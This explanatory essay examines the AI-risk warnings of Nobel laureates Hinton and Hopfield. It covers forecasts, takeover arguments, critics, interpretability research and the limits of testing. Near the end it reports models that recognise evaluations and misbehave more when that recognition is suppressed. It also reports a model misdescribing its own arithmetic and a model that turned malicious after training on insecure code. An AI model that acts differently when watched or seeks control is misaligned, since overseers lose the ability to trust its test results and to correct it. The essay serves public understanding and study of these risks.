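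More recent forecasts by others are much shorter. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long the tasks that a model completes 50 per cent of the time would take a skilled human. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend held until December 2028, when Hinton's period begins, the figure would be about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. But METR's tasks are largely software, and a model that can do long software tasks isn't necessarily smarter than people at everything. In the same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is before Hinton's period begins, though in 2024 he thought a shorter wait was "just possible".

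Hinton's own timeline has changed less than his tone. Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, reports that Hinton said in November 2026 that he had been telling people it might happen within ten years, and that it was frightening to hear Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, speak of 18 months. Ten years from then is 2036, the middle of Hinton's old range. Yet he told an audience in Toronto that month that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. In the headline of Sanganee's article, Hinton warns that AI will kill us in three years, which goes well beyond his words. It was Christiano who saw a high risk of a takeover within three years.

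### From the baby to maternal instincts

In Stockholm, Hinton had treated a baby's control over its mother as an exception that showed how hard it would be to control AI, but by August 2025 he had made it the basis of his plan. At Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even when it was much more powerful than them. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically. He was still urging the idea in New York in the spring of 2026, and cognitive scientists were disputing it, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

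The proposal's strength is that it addresses what the AI wants. A system that wanted to escape human control would have reason to look for a way, and a more intelligent one would be more likely to find it. But mothers often overrule their babies, so a maternal AI would be in charge and people would depend on its kindness. Unlike babies, people in Hinton's picture would never outgrow that dependence. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, objected to the framing at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, was more receptive. He said Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, which is to design AI so that it can act only on the objectives people give it, within built-in limits such as submission to humans.

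### Researchers who reject the argument

LeCun nevertheless rejects the idea that AI will want to take over. He argues that intelligence is separate from the desire to dominate, which people have because they evolved as a social species. Hinton's argument about subgoals is a good reply, because an AI that wants only to finish its task may still find control useful. LeCun's stronger point is that engineers can choose a different design, but this is less reassuring because companies are not building their most capable systems that way.

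In 2019, Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, criticized a standard example in which an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide decides to get rid of people. She found it incoherent to imagine a machine that is brilliant at everything except understanding what its instructions mean. Hinton conceded most of this when he used the same example in 2026. He said a moderately intelligent AI might make that mistake, but a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. He still worries about whether it would care. Ma quotes him as saying of present AIs that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them".

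Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence isn't power, and that people can use the kinds of safeguards engineers use for other dangerous technology to limit what AI systems are allowed to do. Hinton's answer is that an AI wouldn't need to act in the physical world. He told the BBC, in an interview that The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) covers, that it could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people". This shows how an AI might do enormous damage, but running the world afterwards is much harder, and he says little about that. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards also have to work in practice, and OpenAI's failed before the attack on Hugging Face.

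Hinton's best-known estimate is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, called the estimate "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. The second claim goes too far, since Hinton was right about neural networks when most of his field was wrong. But he was wrong in 2016 when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Huang's criticism of the extinction estimate has some merit, and Hinton largely accepts it. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years was "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one.

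His defense is that you wouldn't get on a bus if someone told you it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. This comparison assumes that the passenger can choose not to board. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that Hinton also thinks AI development won't stop, so his comparison supports making AI safer rather than halting its development.

### What he asks of governments

On the night of the prize announcement in October 2024, Hinton told Adam Smith that everyone knows the answer to climate change is to stop burning carbon, but he had no such recipe for AI. His one concrete request was for governments to force big companies to spend far more of their resources on safety research, so that firms like OpenAI couldn't put it "on the back burner". Smith asked about the Asilomar conferences, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Hinton admired them but expected AI to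 be harder, because it has many more practical uses. At the banquet, as BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* records, he said that safety would not be the top priority of firms that chase short-term profits.

By the autumn of 2026, Hinton was asking for more. After a closed briefing for US senators in September, he said that Congress might have only a year left to act. He wanted independent evaluators to test models, and compared this to the US government's safety checks on drugs before they go on sale. In October, as Constantin reported, he and about 400 other scientists asked for a global organization to write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and to keep a log of any that escaped.

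Hinton is less consistent about how fast AI should develop. He told *The Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel and not its brakes, but in the same month Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reported that he supported slowing AI down. In November, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, described him as firmly in favor of slowing down. Drug-style approval would slow companies anyway, so the two positions are closer in practice than they sound.

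### His regret, and Turing's warning

Asked what he could have done differently, Hinton said he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner. He had always thought superintelligence was a long way off. He recalled that Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, had seen the problem in the early 1950s and written "about one sentence" implying that people are finished once machines get smarter than them.

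His memory is nearly right. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing didn't say that people would be finished. In a BBC talk the same year, he considered keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even then we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years, so he had less reason for urgency than Hinton.

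In Stockholm, Hinton's only regret was that he had not started worrying sooner. By November 2026 he was less sure about the work itself. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* takes its headline from his comment about AI.

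## Hopfield's warning about systems nobody understands

No transcript or detailed account of Hopfield's official filmed interview is known, so whatever he said about AI in it is unconfirmed. He was concerned about AI before he won the prize. Aguirre (2024), in *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners*, notes that in March 2023 Hopfield signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign it.

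Most of Hopfield's known remarks about the danger date from 8 October 2024, the day of the prize announcement. "I share his worries," he said of Hinton, in what Skuse calls his Nobel interview. Skuse's article came out before Nobel Week, so the quotation is presumably from the telephone call that Nobel Prize Conversations' *First Reactions* (2024) dates to 8 October. Hopfield did not predict a takeover, but explained that when something looks very powerful and you don't understand why, you don't know how to control it, "or if control is an issue".

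At Princeton's press conference the same day, Hopfield called modern AI systems "absolute marvels" but found it "very, very unnerving" that people don't understand how they work (CGTN, *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create*, 2024). As a physicist, he was bothered that he couldn't tell how far the technology might go.

Hopfield doesn't seem to have developed the argument much in public since then. The slides for his Nobel lecture on 8 December 2024 don't mention AI risk, and end with the question of how mind emerges from brain. The description of his podcast with Adam Smith, which Nobel Prize Conversations released on 9 July 2025, mentions his "greatest fears" about AI but doesn't name them.

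### Knowing the parts but not the whole

Hopfield's parents were both physicists, and he grew up thinking of physics more as an attitude than a subject. In an essay quoted in *John Hopfield on what physics is* (2024), he wrote that "you should be able to take anything apart", study how the pieces relate, do experiments, and reach a quantitative understanding of what the thing does.

A neural network's developers can read every weight and repeat every calculation, yet they still can't say in general what the network will do. Hopfield explained that large, complex systems can have properties that nobody could intuit from their elementary particles. "You have to say the system contains some new physics," he told the press conference, according to *PU’s John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics* (Gilpin, 2024). Physicists call such properties emergent, and *Emergence of brains* (2025) describes the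 2024 prize as celebrating new kinds of them.

A simple model of a magnet has this kind of property. Each atom points up or down, and two neighbors that point in opposite directions have 2 units more energy than two that point the same way, as in the energy formula for a Hopfield network. Heat still makes some neighbors point in opposite directions. These rules describe the parts completely, but they don't make it obvious whether most atoms in a large piece of the material will point the same way, which would make it a magnet.

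The answer depends on the arrangement. If the atoms form a single line, the probability that two neighbors disagree at temperature T is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(2/T))

At T = 0.2, about 1 in 22,000 neighboring pairs of atoms point in opposite directions, so a line of a million atoms has about 45 breaks where the direction switches. Cooling makes breaks rarer, but at any temperature above absolute zero a long enough line still has some, and the stretches pointing up and down cancel out, so the line is not a magnet.

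On a square grid, reversing a patch of atoms leaves neighbouring atoms pointing in opposite directions all along the patch's edge. Large reversed patches therefore take a lot of energy to form and are rare at low temperatures. At T = 2.2, about 89 per cent of the atoms in a very large grid point the same way. At T = 2.3, there is no majority. The change happens at about T = 2.27, even though the rule for each pair of atoms is the same above and below that temperature.

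Ernst Ising, the German physicist who solved the model for a line of spins in the 1920s, wrongly concluded that a three-dimensional block wouldn't be a magnet either, even though he knew all its parts and interactions. But Lars Onsager solved the model exactly for a square grid in 1944, so people may still be able to calculate a property that nobody can guess. Hopfield's argument is about what people don't know yet, and it gives no reason to think they can't find out.

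Neural networks are harder to understand than magnets because their weights are all different. Physics Today points out that Hopfield's network has the same form as a spin glass, a material that is notoriously difficult to analyze, and that he simulated only 30 to 100 neurons. Even the four-unit network described earlier could settle into a pattern that nobody had stored. Large language models have billions of weights, and training has given them a nonrandom structure, so the methods physicists use to average over a disordered material are hard to apply to them.

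Hopfield worried that "some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in the works". A later experiment by Betley and colleagues is a good example of what he meant. They trained a model on insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers about other subjects.

### Ice-nine, the bomb and genetic engineering

Hopfield illustrated his warning with ice-nine, from Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle*. In the novel, a physicist invents a form of ice that is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more ice-nine, eventually freezing the oceans. Ice-nine is a good example of a collective property because only the arrangement of its water molecules is new. It is a weaker example of a system nobody understands, because characters in the novel know what it does and are careless with it.

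Something similar happened to a real drug, the HIV medicine ritonavir. Abbott Laboratories had sold it in capsules for about two years when, in 1998, the molecule began to crystallize in a more stable form that dissolved poorly and that nobody at the company had known existed. Tiny seeds of the new crystal spread through the factory, and Abbott had to withdraw the capsules until it found another way to make them.

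Hopfield also compared AI with nuclear physics and biological engineering, two technologies he had watched develop that can do great good or great harm. He said in The Phoenix's *Nobel Laureate John Hopfield ’54 H’92 on Role of Liberal Arts Foundation* (31 October 2024) that people now understand the physics of nuclear weapons and the remaining issue is much more political. If so, the nuclear comparison fits his argument badly, because understanding the technology hasn't made it safe.

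Understanding a system helps people predict accidents, though not perfectly. In 1954, American designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. They overlooked this one reaction even though they knew the bomb's basic physics well. AI developers don't have a comparable theory for calculating what a new model will be able to do.

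Biology is a closer match. Princeton University reported that Hopfield said AI is where gene editing was a few decades ago, when he and other scientists drew up ethical guardrails for it. He probably meant the genetic engineering of the 1970s, since today's gene-editing tools are newer. In 1974 biologists voluntarily put off some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they couldn't predict how the results would behave. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on levels of containment to match the suspected danger. Later work turned out safer than many had feared, and US authorities relaxed the rules.

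The biologists stopped, worked out precautions and learned from contained experiments, which is roughly what the letter Hopfield signed in 2023 asked of AI companies. None of the leading companies paused in response. Most of the biologists relied on public grants, so a government agency could enforce the guidelines by threatening to cut their funding, but AI companies have their own money and are racing one another.

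### Where his reasoning differs from Hinton's

Hinton argues that AI could take over if it becomes more intelligent than people. Hopfield's worry also covers systems that are much less capable than people, or have no intelligence at all, like the ritonavir crystals. On 6 May 2010, for example, automated trading programs helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent in one afternoon, mostly within minutes. None of the programs was clever, and no one intended the fall, which came from how the programs reacted to one another.

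The fall stopped after an exchange halted trading in one futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon recovered most of their losses. People can usually switch off a system that is less capable than they are, or repair the damage. Hopfield's argument is more worrying when combined with Hinton's, because there is then reason both to expect surprises from AI and to fear that people won't be able to correct them.

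Hopfield seems to have shared some of Hinton's fear. He told the press conference that he worried about anything that says it is faster and bigger than you and asks whether you can live with it peacefully. According to Fast Company Middle East's *AI pioneers win Nobel Prize in physics*, he also mentioned George Orwell's *1984*, in which the danger is how a government uses technology.

Nick Frosst, Hinton's first hire at Google's AI lab in Toronto and later a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said in the same report that he didn't think neural networks "as they exist today" posed an existential risk. This is a reasonable answer to Hinton, whose fear was mostly about future systems. It answers Hopfield less well, because he would want to know how Frosst can be sure of a model's limits without understanding it. Frosst could reply that millions of people had already used such models without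 catastrophe, which is evidence about those models but not their successors.

The two laureates also wanted somewhat different research. Hopfield called understanding "an essential need of the field". He told The Phoenix that machine learning was too narrow to be a good undergraduate major, and recommended a broader base, such as computer science or neuroscience. Hinton wanted many of the best young researchers to work on AI safety, and wanted governments to make large companies supply the computing power. Understanding is part of that work but isn't enough, because an AI might seek control even if people knew exactly how it worked. And some safety measures, such as keeping an AI off the internet, don't require anyone to understand it.

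### Taking a language model apart

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, so it is the most direct test of Hopfield's worry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduces its interpretability work by admitting that "nobody really knows how they work internally". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a way to reverse-engineer a network: divide it into parts, work out what each part does, and check the explanation by experiment. This method resembles Hopfield's description of physics. Even the first step is hard, because a single unit usually takes part in many unrelated computations.

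Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic partly got past that step in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second network to imitate much of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal processing, using 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret than the model's own units. Then they traced which features influenced which others as the model answered a question.

In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace suggested that the model first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". To check, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step rather than just recalling a link between Dallas and Austin.

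They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the answer while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model incorrectly described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. Nobody had programmed the method it actually used.

Researchers can sometimes find out how a network does something. But the tracing gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and understanding how the network handled even a short prompt could take a person several hours. Each success also explains only one answer. Hopfield was worried about behavior that nobody has thought to look for, and a method that starts from a chosen question is not well suited to finding it.

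Some leading researchers have since lowered their aims. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team would judge its work by tasks it could test on current models. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. His team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and would now favor safety work that could prove useful within 18 months.

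The most promising tools turn a network's internal activity into text. For example, Anthropic's researchers have trained language models to answer questions in English about their own activations, the values their units take as the models run. According to Lindsey's update, such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, though his team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

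This supports Hopfield's premise, since some of the people best placed to explain these systems have stopped making a full explanation their main goal. But a few good measurements of a neural network might be enough, as they are for a gas. Physicists measure a gas's temperature and pressure, and would have little use for a complete list of molecular positions. However, they have a theory that connects temperature to what a gas will do next, while nobody has a theory that guarantees a monitor's English summary includes whatever matters.

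### Relying on tests instead

Engineers and doctors often rely on things they can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works, and no one yet fully understands how general anesthetics work. Doctors trusted these drugs because they had seen how patients responded. On this view, developers should test AI models thoroughly and worry less about what goes on inside them.

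This reply works for a system that stays the same and is used in familiar conditions. Aspirin has been the same molecule since the 1890s, but AI companies replace their models within months, and each new one can do things its predecessor couldn't. Even for a drug, long testing isn't always enough. Abbott had made about 240 batches of ritonavir capsules without this problem before the second crystal form appeared.

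Unlike drugs in a trial, language models can also often recognize that they are being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved less than earlier ones but sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. In one of the case studies that Nanda says influenced him, Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns that represented this suspicion and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good results had partly depended on recognizing the test. In almost every case, though, it did no worse than the earlier models.
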